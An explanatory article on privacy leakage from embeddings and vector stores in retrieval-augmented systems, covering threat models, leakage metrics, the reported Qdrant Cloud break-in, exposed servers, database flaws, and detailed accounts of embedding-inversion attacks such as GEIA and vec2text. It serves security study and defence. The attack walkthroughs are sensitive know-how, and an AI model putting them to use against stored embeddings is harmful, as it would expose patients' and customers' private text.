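# Information leakage from embeddings and vector stores in retrieval-augmented systems

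## What does a vector store hold, and who might read it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a research team at Facebook (now Meta) in 2020. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, so it tends to give plausible wrong answers to questions about one hospital's patients or one firm's contracts. With RAG, the operator keeps such documents outside the model and can change them daily without any retraining.

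To find relevant passages, most of these systems use a model called an encoder to turn each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. A vector store, also called a vector database, holds the embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query. Hospitals, law firms and software companies now fill vector stores with confidential material, and for years many of them assumed that embeddings reveal nothing about the original text. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, a 2024 paper on reconstructing text from embeddings, described hosted services that tell customers it is safe to upload private data because the services receive only embeddings.

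### One document's path

Suppose a hospital adds a discharge letter to an assistant that its doctors use. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process that follows into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the letter and splits it into chunks, passages of about a paragraph that each get one embedding. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, a large chunk obscures its main point and a small one can split an idea. The encoder then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, whose length depends on the encoder and not on the length of the chunk. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) gives 768 numbers for GTR-base, an open model, 1,024 for Mistral's mistral-embed and 1,536 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An encoder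 therefore uses as many numbers for ten words as for a hundred, which is one reason to expect short texts to be easier to recover.

Retrieval starts when a doctor asks, for example, which patients came off lithium in the spring. The same encoder turns the question into an embedding, and the store returns the chunks with the nearest embeddings, usually a fixed number, k. Many systems then use a slower model, called a re-ranker, to improve their order. In the generation step, the software puts the text of the top chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that. The model cannot work from the stored embeddings, so a readable copy of every chunk has to exist somewhere.

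"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from a common origin. For a query q and a stored vector v, one multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(q, v) = (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + q_d v_d) / (‖q‖ · ‖v‖)

Suppose a query has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds one chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and another at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The first chunk's cosine similarity to the query is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60, so the store ranks the first chunk higher. A score of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Text search favors cosine similarity because it ignores the length of the vectors and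 compares only their direction, according to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026).

Comparing a query with every stored vector takes too long in a large collection, so most stores use an approximate index, which can occasionally miss a true neighbour. A graph index, most commonly HNSW, links each vector to its near neighbours and a few distant ones. A search follows these links towards the query until no linked vector is closer. A cluster index, such as IVF, groups the vectors around central points and compares the query only with vectors in the few nearest groups.

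### What a record contains

The vector is only one field in a vector store's record. *Points*, a documentation page for the open-source vector database Qdrant, describes a record as an identifier, a vector and an optional "payload". According to Qdrant's *Payload*, the payload can hold anything that fits into JSON, a common format for structured data. Other products call it metadata. It might include the document's owner, date, department or customer. Its main use is the metadata filter, which limits search results by labels stored with each record, such as owner, role or tenant.

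The metadata very often includes the text too. The documentation for Pinecone, a hosted vector database, tells developers to store each chunk as its own entry, with a field for the chunk's text and an identifier that begins with the source document's identifier. Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, writes each chunk's text into the metadata by default. Users can turn this off, but the retrieval software must then fetch the text from somewhere else.

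Research on reconstructing text from embeddings matters less when the stored records include the text, because anyone who obtains them can read it directly. Bodea and colleagues found no mention of protecting these stored chunks in the 72 papers they examined. This gap is odd, since the chunks are the easiest thing to steal in the default arrangement.

Reconstructing text from embeddings matters most when the text is absent from the store or protected separately. Cursor, an AI code editor, is an example. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, its servers turn a customer's code into embeddings and discard the code, keeping the vectors, obfuscated file paths and line numbers. A search returns paths and line numbers, which the editor uses to look up the code on the customer's machine. Cursor also states there that the vectors "can't be reverse-engineered back to source code". Its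 earlier security documentation was more careful. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a passage in which Cursor conceded that embeddings can be reversed in some cases. Cursor called an attack on its own store "somewhat difficult", but granted that an intruder there could definitely learn things about the indexed code.

The earlier wording is better supported. Hussain (2026), in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, an account by a company that sells AI tools to legal teams, explains why by comparing embeddings with cryptographic hashes. Hash designers try to destroy all structure in the input, which took decades of specialised work to do well, whereas encoder designers want to preserve structure because search depends on it. Harvey therefore gives embeddings the same encryption and deletion dates as their source documents. Deletion dates are easy to overlook, but Elaasar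 and Lopes point out that an organisation that keeps only embeddings to comply with a data-minimisation policy may still be holding recoverable text.

### Four observers

Whether a store leaks depends on who is looking. Published attacks start from four quite different positions.

The best-placed reader is someone who holds a copy of the store, such as a thief with a stolen backup or the company that runs the service. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that in the usual cloud arrangement the provider may see the queries, the retrieved passages and the embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes assume that such an attacker has one or more vectors, knows which encoder produced them, and can run texts of their own through that encoder. The attacker does not have the original texts and cannot see the encoder's inner workings. On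 this definition, a vector copied from a memory cache or from traffic between two services is as useful to the attacker as one from the database.

Another possible reader is a user or tenant with legitimate access to part of the store. A tenant is one of several customers or departments that share an installation. Tenants can search and receive results from their own part, perhaps with similarity scores. The concern is that they could also learn about other parts. Bodea and colleagues note that proposals for protecting the underlying documents mostly address personal data that reaches end users, and that exposure to unauthorised people inside the organisation has received much less attention.

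An outsider who can only ask questions and read the answers, without seeing vectors or scores, has the least information. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give the example of an attacker who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient.

The last possible reader is a server that handles only protected vectors. The document owner distrusts the hosting company, and so encrypts or otherwise transforms the embeddings before upload. The server must still find the stored vectors near a query, so many schemes preserve some information about distances. Unless the scheme hides it, the access pattern (which stored items each query touches or returns) is also visible to the server.

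Attackers of all these kinds also differ in their prior knowledge. Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can see inside the system and, separately, by whether they already know some of its documents. For attacks on vectors, the most useful prior knowledge is a set of aligned pairs, each consisting of an original (a text or its embedding) and the stored vector made from it. If the store uses a public encoder and leaves its output unchanged, anyone can produce such pairs by running texts through the encoder. If the owner has added a secret transformation, the attacker has to obtain genuine pairs some other way, and much of the disagreement over particular defences is about how likely that is.

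### Three kinds of leakage

The hospital letter can leak in three ways. Suppose one of its chunks contains the words "the patient stopped taking lithium in March".

Embedding inversion means reconstructing all or part of a text from its embedding. A perfect inversion returns that sentence, and a partial one might return only the drug and the month.

Attribute inference means predicting a sensitive fact about a text or its author from the embedding without reconstructing the text. For example, an attacker might train a classifier that labels the letter as psychiatric.

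Membership inference means determining whether a given document is in the store. For example, an attacker who already has a letter, or a good guess at it, may learn that a particular hospital holds it. Arzanipour and colleagues define this as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from the collection or from outside it. The attacker puts a question to the system, receives the answer together with the chosen document, and guesses whether the document came from the collection. The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Differential privacy turns the same idea, that a single document should barely change what an observer sees, into a mathematical bound.

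A minority of research on attacking RAG concerns leakage. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 attack papers and found that 42 were mainly about planting malicious text in the collection, while 16 were about inferring or extracting private content.

### How researchers score an attack

The strictest score for inversion is the exact-match rate, the share of texts that the attack recovers word for word. Researchers must still choose what counts as a match. Elaasar and Lopes, for example, ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces.

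Most reconstructions are imperfect, so researchers also report word overlap, in several versions. Token F1 measures how many words (strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words) the two texts share, regardless of order. It balances the share of the original that the attack recovered against the share of the reconstruction that is correct. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four consecutive words, which makes it the most sensitive to phrasing. All run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers. Applied to the sentence about lithium, they give quite different verdicts:

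| Reconstruction | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Drug recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in March the patient stopped taking lithium | no | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | yes |
| the patient stopped taking aspirin in March | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 | no |
| a patient on lithium | no | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | yes |

The third line has the worst scores but arguably does more harm than the second. Real results show similar gaps. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), which introduced the inversion method vec2text, reports a BLEU of 14.5 and a token F1 of 51.5 on 128-token news articles. The reconstructions contained about half the words but few of the original phrases. A reader could judge the recovery poor from BLEU alone or substantial from token F1 alone. Some papers calculate BLEU sentence by sentence, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) does, and others over the whole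 test set, as Elaasar and Lopes do, so small differences in BLEU between papers mean little.

Some scores measure closeness of meaning instead, through either the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction or BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context. These scores tend to be high. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose they tested, including a case in which only 11.1% of texts matched exactly. They add that BERTScore does not show whether names or numbers were recovered.

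That requires a leakage rate, the share of sensitive items that the attack recovers. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) marks the sensitive words in each sentence beforehand and checks which of them appear in the reconstruction. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) counts recovered names of people, places and the like. It also reports the rate for filler words such as "the", since an attack that recovers only filler has achieved little. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) uses a much looser test on emails from the energy company Enron. It reports the percentage of reconstructions that a language model judges would "leak any information about the original email", so even quite vague reconstructions could produce a high score.

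Membership inference and yes-or-no attribute inference call for different measures. For membership inference, the true positive rate is the share of documents in the store that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of documents outside it that the attack flags. An attack normally scores each document and the attacker chooses a threshold, so the two rates rise and fall together. The area under the curve (AUC) of true positive rate against false positive rate summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

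AUC can make an attack look more effective than it is. If someone tests 100,000 letters, of which 1,000 are in the store, an attack with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 600 members and 4,950 non-members, so nearly nine in ten of the letters it flags are not in the store. An attack with a true positive rate of only 20% but a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 200 members and 99 non-members, which is accurate enough for an attacker to act on. *BudgetLeak* (2025), a study of membership inference on RAG systems, therefore reports the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives as well as AUC. It also reports plain accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%, though real stores are seldom so balanced.

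A defence must also be judged by how useful it leaves the store, since deleting the vectors would stop all of these attacks. The standard measure is retrieval recall, or recall@k, which Amanbayev and colleagues define as the share of the true k nearest neighbours that a search returns. If a protected store finds nine of the ten chunks that an exact search over the original embeddings would find, its recall@10 is 0.9. Recall doesn't measure whether those ten chunks helped with the question, so some studies use nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of the vec2text work, reports nDCG@10 alongside BLEU at increasing levels of added noise, so readers can compare the loss in search quality with the reduction in recovered text.

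## Have vector stores been breached in practice?

Intruders have broken into at least one large vector-store service. In December 2026 Qdrant, the German company behind the open-source Qdrant database, told customers that outsiders had gained administrative access to part of its cloud service, which runs the database for customers. Qdrant has not established that they took any customer's data. The rest of the public evidence concerns a leaked key, flaws in the database software, and stores that their owners left open to the internet.

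### The break-in at Qdrant Cloud

The fullest public account is Antipov (2026), *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* ("Qdrant hacked. Hackers seized administrative access to the cloud"), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab about Qdrant's notice to customers. Qdrant's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 3 December, and their investigation found that intruders had been inside since late November, at least three days earlier.

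The intruders got in with stolen credentials that Qdrant used to automate internal operations. Qdrant has not explained how the intruders stole them. Such credentials belong to a program, which cannot approve a login on a phone, so they often lack the second check that protects staff accounts. The intruders gained administrative privileges over part of the system that manages the cloud service. From there they obtained more credentials, which gave them access to the systems that run customers' clusters. A cluster is the machine or group of machines that holds one customer's database.

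According to Antipov, the intruders kept interfering after Qdrant discovered them. Between 15:10 and 15:55 UTC on 3 December, a change to database credentials disrupted the web console, the cluster-management API, and software downloads for "hybrid" customers, who run the database on their own machines while Qdrant manages it remotely. Service returned after Qdrant reset the compromised credentials. The company then revoked the stolen access, tightened network restrictions and expanded its logging, and its cloud partners' incident teams joined the investigation.

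Little has become public since. On 6 December, a few hours after Antipov's article appeared, Qdrant posted *Security maintenance* (2026), a notice of urgent work on its clusters in Microsoft's Southeast Asia region. Within 75 minutes it had posted similar notices for regions in Britain, Germany and the eastern United States. Each cluster would go offline for 30 to 60 minutes while engineers replaced the machines it ran on. Even clusters spread over several machines would go offline, although operators can normally keep these running by replacing one machine at a time, so Qdrant was evidently in a hurry.

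None of the four notices mentions the break-in. Replacing machines is a sensible way to remove anything an intruder may have left on them, but it is also a common way to install an urgent patch. Qdrant had already announced maintenance in six Microsoft regions at 19:54 UTC on 3 December, four hours after the disruption ended. These included all four regions that it returned to on 6 December, and it did not describe the work as security-related. *Qdrant Cloud* (2026), a page on the status-tracking site outages.live, reproduces that announcement and lists Qdrant's other incidents from the previous 90 days, but has no entry for the 3 December disruption. A customer who relied on the status page would have had little reason to suspect a break-in.

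It is still unclear how many organisations the break-in affected, who the intruders were, and how much data they could have copied. Qdrant Cloud runs on Amazon's and Google's infrastructure as well as Microsoft's, and the company had not explained how far the break-in reached into each kind of installation.

### What the intruders could read without inverting anything

A break-in like this gives an outsider the same access as the company that hosts the store, the best-placed of the observers described earlier. Most of the protections that customers can see do not restrict that access. Qdrant lists encryption of data in transit, limits on which internet addresses may connect, role-based permissions, and access keys that it never stores in readable form. These measures protect the customer's own connection to the database. Someone with administrative control of the machines bypasses them, and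 would be hindered only if the data stayed encrypted while the store was searching it.

If the hospital in the earlier example had stored the text of its discharge letters in the payload of an affected cluster, an intruder who reached the records could have read them directly. Antipov notes that the clusters could contain internal documents, personal data and commercial information in plain text, depending on how customers built their applications.

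Inversion becomes relevant when the customer has kept the text elsewhere, as Cursor does. Many stores probably hold no full text but keep titles, file names or short summaries in the metadata. A title such as "Termination agreement, J. Okafor" may tell an intruder enough without inversion.

This difference has legal consequences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally report a breach of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The decision is easy for a hospital that stored letters in the payload, but one that stored only vectors has to judge whether somebody could reconstruct the letters from them. It would judge wrongly if it believed the old assurance that embeddings reveal nothing.

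The intruders also held credentials that could read the directory of Qdrant Cloud account holders. Qdrant's public description of its security says that it restricts and audits access to its infrastructure, but it did not log reads of this directory, so its investigators cannot rule out that someone copied customers' names and email addresses. The company advised customers to replace their access keys, search any logs they had for unfamiliar connections, and look for unexpected changes in their databases. It also warned them about fraudsters posing as Qdrant staff, who could use a customer list even without any stored documents.

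### Stores left open to the internet

In 2024 Naphtali Deutsch, a researcher at the security firm Legit Security, looked for vector databases that anyone on the internet could query. He found about 30 servers that required no login and held plainly sensitive company material, including private emails and customers' personal details. That is a small number, but it includes only servers whose contents he recognised as sensitive, so it is stronger evidence of harm than a count of all the servers that respond.

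Wider scans produce much larger totals that are harder to interpret. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, meaning network addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2% of them, about 735, required authentication at the level of HTTP, the protocol that web servers use. The total covers AI endpoints in general, so it does not estimate the number of open vector stores. Endpoints without HTTP authentication may still protect their data, since some applications let anyone load the first page and ask for a password there. Some of the endpoints may also be empty test installations.

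A vector store that requires an access key can still be exposed if the key leaks. PointGuard AI, which sells security tools for AI systems, describes such a weakness in AnythingLLM, an application for asking questions about one's own documents. In affected installations, someone who had not logged in could obtain the access key for the vector database. PointGuard AI found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the weakness. A leaked key could leave the database about as exposed as having no login, because the server cannot identify who is using a valid key.

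### Flaws in the database software

Vector databases also have ordinary software bugs, and some of these let users bypass access rules that the owner has set correctly. One example is a flaw in Qdrant described in NVD's *CVE-2026-25628 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities. From version 1.9.3 until the fix in 1.16.0, the database let a user choose its log file without properly checking the choice, so the user could make the server add text to files unrelated to logging.

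Exploiting the flaw required only read-only access, which is all an ordinary search application needs and which owners grant on the assumption that the holder cannot change anything. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6654*, an entry in a Russian security company's own vulnerability database, reports that attackers could in some cases also run their own code on the server. That would free them from the database's permissions, including any metadata filter that had limited them to one department's records.

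MITRE's *Qdrant affected by arbitrary file write via `/logger` endpoint* (2026), the record in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. The attack is difficult, but its consequences are serious. An attacker can work over the network with few privileges, and the damage can spread beyond the database.

This flaw does not explain the break-in at Qdrant Cloud, which Qdrant attributes to stolen credentials. Positive Technologies notes that the cloud service was not vulnerable because its configuration directory cannot be written to. Only people running their own copies were at risk, and they remain exposed until they upgrade. GCVE's *CVE-2024-3829* (2024) records an earlier Qdrant flaw of the same type that let an attacker read and write files while the database was restoring itself from a snapshot, a saved copy of its contents.

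### How OWASP lists the risk

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software risks many companies use as checklists. Its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models includes a new eighth entry, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses".

The OWASP entry covers five different problems. The first is unauthorised access to a store and its sensitive content, which is the danger in the Qdrant break-in and the open servers. The second is leakage between users or tenants who share a store, which OWASP groups with the separate problem of sources that contradict each other. The third is embedding inversion. The fourth is malicious text that someone plants in the collection, and the fifth is unwanted changes in how a model responds once it starts answering from retrieved documents.

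OWASP recommends permissions that the store enforces, checks on where documents come from, a review whenever an owner combines datasets, and tamper-proof logs of retrieval. Access control and logging would have helped in most of the cases above. None of the four measures reduces how much text someone can recover from vectors they have already copied. The entry lists inversion as a risk, but its three example scenarios concern planted text, leakage between groups with different permissions, and a change in a model's tone.

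The OWASP list is a poor guide to how often these incidents happen, because OWASP compiles it largely from practitioners' judgement. Eighth place does not imply that anyone has counted them.

### No reported case of inversion

None of the reports on these incidents describes an intruder turning stolen embeddings back into text. No such case appears to be public elsewhere either, but this offers little reassurance.

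Few thieves would have had a reason to invert stolen embeddings, since the original text is often stored beside them. The absence of inversion in such thefts does not show whether it would work against a store that holds only vectors.

Inversion would also be very hard to detect, because the thief does it on their own machine after copying the data, where the victim's logs can't record it. Criminals crack stolen password databases offline too, but the public eventually finds out because the passwords turn up in attempts to log in to other services. A reconstructed discharge letter would leave no similar evidence. If its contents appeared in a blackmail message, the hospital would probably suspect that someone had stolen the letter itself.

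Victims often cannot tell whether data was stolen, as with Qdrant, where access to the user directory was not logged. They also cannot know what an intruder later did with the data, so notices to customers describe access to the data rather than its later use.

Finally, the harm may come years after the theft. A thief can keep stolen vectors until better inversion methods appear, and a patient's medical history, unlike a password, cannot be changed in the meantime. Experiments therefore give better evidence of the danger, because researchers know the original text and can measure how much of it an attack recovers.

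## How much text can be recovered from an embedding?

In published experiments, attackers have often recovered a single sentence word for word from its embedding. They have typically recovered about half the words of a hundred-word passage and little of its phrasing. Results differ widely between encoders and kinds of text, and also depend on how long the attacker searches.

### Why recovery is possible

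An embedding can hold far more information than a short text contains. An encoder first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A text of 32 tokens, or about 25 words, therefore takes about 32 × 15 = 480 bits to store. GTR-base, the open encoder mentioned earlier, turns that text into 768 numbers, normally stored at 32 bits each, for a total of 768 × 32 = 24,576 bits. That is about 51 times what the text requires.

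By this count alone, one embedding could hold roughly 1,600 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that vectors can hold texts of about that length. Researchers adjusted the numbers in a vector until a language model could reproduce a long passage from it. However, they made those vectors for storage, while a retrieval encoder only has to put similar texts near each other and may lose the wording.

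An embedding can therefore have enough room to store a text without the text being recoverable from it. An encoder that gave every text the same 768 numbers, for example, would reveal nothing about any of them. Real encoders also lose information, as Jack Morris, first author of the vec2text paper, explains in *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024). Each step of a neural network can keep or lose information about its input but can't add any. Information can be lost when a common step sets every negative number to zero, and again when the encoder averages the vectors for the individual tokens into one at the end.

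How much text can be recovered depends on whether different texts have the same embedding. If "the patient stopped taking lithium in March" and "the patient stopped taking lithium in April" had identical embeddings, no attacker could tell which one the hospital had stored. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, argued that the averaging rules out a perfect inverse. Morris reports that in practice his team never saw two texts with the same embedding. Encoder training pulls the embeddings of texts with similar meanings together but does not require them to be identical, so a small change in wording usually causes a small change in the embedding, which inversion attacks exploit.

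### From word lists to sentences

The earliest attacks, such as Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan's in 2020, recovered only unordered words. A word list loses a lot of information, since "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" produce the same list. Li and colleagues also found that the recovered words were mostly filler such as "the" and "to".

The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) generates whole sentences. The attacker collects texts similar to the ones they hope to recover and runs them through the encoder. They then train a language model to generate each text word by word, with its embedding placed where the first word would normally go. Given a stolen embedding, the trained model generates the sentence to which it assigns the highest probability.

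Li and colleagues tested GEIA on five encoders and two collections of text, one of casual chat with sentences of about 12 words and the other of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, averaging 18 words. GEIA recovered around 40% of the names of people, places and the like in the chat and around 15% in the Wikipedia text. The earlier word-list attacks recovered less than 3% in either collection. GEIA had difficulty with specialised names. For example, it usually reproduced a question about the population of Fresno in 2010 but failed to name Fresno in seven of ten attempts, often writing "the city" instead.

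A language model can write plausible chat without any embedding, so some of the overlap might have been guessing. To check, Li and colleagues gave another model the true first word of each sentence and the preceding conversation, but no embedding. It reached a ROUGE-L of 22 out of 100, against 56 to 65 for GEIA, so most of the recovered wording came from the embeddings.

*Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* repeated the experiments in 2025 and got figures for GEIA within one or two percent of the originals, although the older attacks did somewhat better than Li and colleagues had reported. The conditions favoured the attacker, however, because the training texts came from the same two collections as the test texts. When the vec2text team ran GEIA on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered none of them exactly and had a BLEU score of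 1.0 out of 100.

### Guess, re-encode, correct

The large improvement came later in 2023 with vec2text, which Morris and three colleagues at Cornell University introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Like GEIA, it starts with a model the attacker has trained to turn an embedding into text. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, the model's first guess usually had the right topic and about two thirds of the right words but almost never matched the passage exactly.

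The team then noticed that when they ran a wrong guess back through the encoder, its embedding was close to the stolen one (an average cosine similarity of 0.91) but not identical. The difference shows that the guess is wrong and gives some information about how. So they trained another model, the corrector, which takes the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, their difference, and the guess's text, and writes a revised text. The attacker encodes the revision and repeats the cycle, and so has to run the encoder during the attack as well as beforehand.

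One of the paper's examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had him born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974. The second had the right year and added that he was a painter and glass artist, but put his birth on 18 August in "Egeland". The third matched the original except for a comma, and the fourth matched it exactly.

On the 32-token Wikipedia passages, encoded with GTR-base, the exact-match rate rose from zero for the first guess to 40.6% after 50 rounds of correction. It reached 92.0% when the attack also kept several candidate texts at each round and continued with those closest to the target. Most of the improvement came from the encoder's feedback. In a separate test, a corrector that saw the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while one trained without this feedback recovered 4.2%.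 Starting from a string of random tokens led to about the same result as starting from a sensible first guess.

An attacker who can run the encoder can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen embedding. Morris and colleagues reason that if the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the reconstructed text is almost certainly the original. An attacker who recovered a quarter of a store's records exactly could therefore tell which records those were.

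The slowest of the 2023 models took about two days to train on four graphics cards, and embedding five million training documents would have cost only about $35 at OpenAI's prices that year. An attacker needs to train the models only once per encoder and can then use them on any embedding from that encoder. Later attacks need much less data, but every method compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still requires either access to the encoder or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

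### Longer texts

The 92% figure is from 2023 and applies to texts of about 25 words, using an attack trained on passages of the same length and source. The exact-match rate was lower for a commercial encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, at 60.9% on web passages cut to 32 tokens and 8.0% on passages averaging 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still had a token F1 of 84 out of 100, so they contained most of the original words.

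Morris and colleagues also ran vec2text on collections from a standard set of search benchmarks, most of which were not used to train the attack. The table lists five of these collections in order of average length. Its last column comes from *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, a reproduction study that reran the published attack model two years later.

| Collection | Average length (tokens) | Token F1 (2023) | BLEU (2023) | BLEU (2025 rerun) |
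|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 86.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 82.6 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 72.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC-News articles | 128 | 51.5 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

In the rerun, recovery also fell as texts got longer, but faster than in the original study. The rerun team suspects that the original team used unreleased versions of the attack model that had trained for longer. They also note that some of the 2023 averages are based on as few as 90 texts. They exactly recovered 94% of 32-token passages encoded with GTR-base, slightly more than the original paper reports.

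Passage length affects recovery partly because the embedding has a fixed size, but also because the attack model may have been trained on passages of a different length. The released model for ada-002 was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and in the rerun it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly. The original team had reported 60.9% with a model trained for 32 tokens. A poor result on short texts may therefore mean only that the attacker used a model trained for longer ones.

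Chunks in a real store are often a paragraph or longer, and some encoders accept thousands of tokens, but Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* describes an attack that needs no model trained for the particular encoder. Its word overlap stayed near 50 out of 100 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens. The attack does much worse than vec2text on short questions and about the same on news articles.

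### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on newer commercial encoders. They trained it on web passages for each of three encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and the older GTR-base. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a short question.

The instructions are requests that people might type to a chatbot. The researchers selected the health-related ones by keywords such as "patient" and "vaccine", and made the paraphrased set by having a language model reword the general ones. The table gives exact-match rates.

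| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

An attack recovered 47.4% of the health questions word for word from an encoder that companies use every day. With 800 texts per category, sampling error could move that figure by three or four points either way. That is too little to explain the wide gaps in the table, but it could easily explain the difference between 7.0% and 6.0% on code. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once, and they warn that another training run might change the rankings.

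The figures in the GTR-base column are lower than the 92% of 2023 because the attack was weaker; the encoder is the same model. In 2023 the researchers trained on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test passages and allowed 50 rounds of correction with several candidates. Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, attacked much shorter texts, and allowed at most five rounds with one candidate. The reproduction study's result on mismatched lengths suggests that the difference in length alone would lower recovery considerably. Elaasar and Lopes do not claim to have found an upper bound, and more searching would probably raise their figures.

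They list other limits. They did not run the attack without an embedding, so they cannot say how much of each score comes from the model's general knowledge of what people write. This is a bigger problem for scores that allow inexact matches than for exact match, because blind guessing would rarely produce a specific twelve-word question. The health questions are not patient records, all the texts are in English, and the study leaves out recent open encoders.

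*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that fills in all the tokens of a 32-token text at once and refines them together, without querying the encoder during the process. Xiao reports that it got 81.3% of tokens right for Qwen3-Embedding, 78.5% for EmbeddingGemma and 77.3% for jina-embeddings-v3, which is made by his employer, Jina AI. These percentages count single tokens, so they are not comparable with exact-match rates. If every token independently had an 81.3% chance of being right, all 32 would be right in only about one in 750 texts. Errors tend to cluster in hard passages, so the true rate is probably higher, but an attack that gets 81% of tokens right can still recover few texts perfectly.

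### Subject matter and encoder

Familiar wording is easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health questions did best because many of them follow patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", though they did not test this. Rewording the general instructions lowered exact matches for all three encoders. In one of their examples, a question about managing "a distributed engineering team" came back as one about managing "a remote team", the more common phrase. Morris and colleagues also found that vec2text was generally better at recovering words common in its training data. Code did worst in Elaasar and Lopes's test, perhaps because a model trained on web prose has seen little of it.

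Unfamiliar text can still sometimes be recovered. The reproduction study encoded passwords from a 2015 leak and tried to recover them from their embeddings. The inversion model for ada-002, which had no special training on passwords, recovered 36% of easy passwords like "sandy13", 22% of medium ones, and 4% of hard ones, which averaged 11 tokens and were sometimes random strings of letters and digits. The model for GTR-base recovered none, and the researchers could not explain why. Each password in the study had its own embedding, whereas a password in a support ticket would share one with the rest of the ticket.

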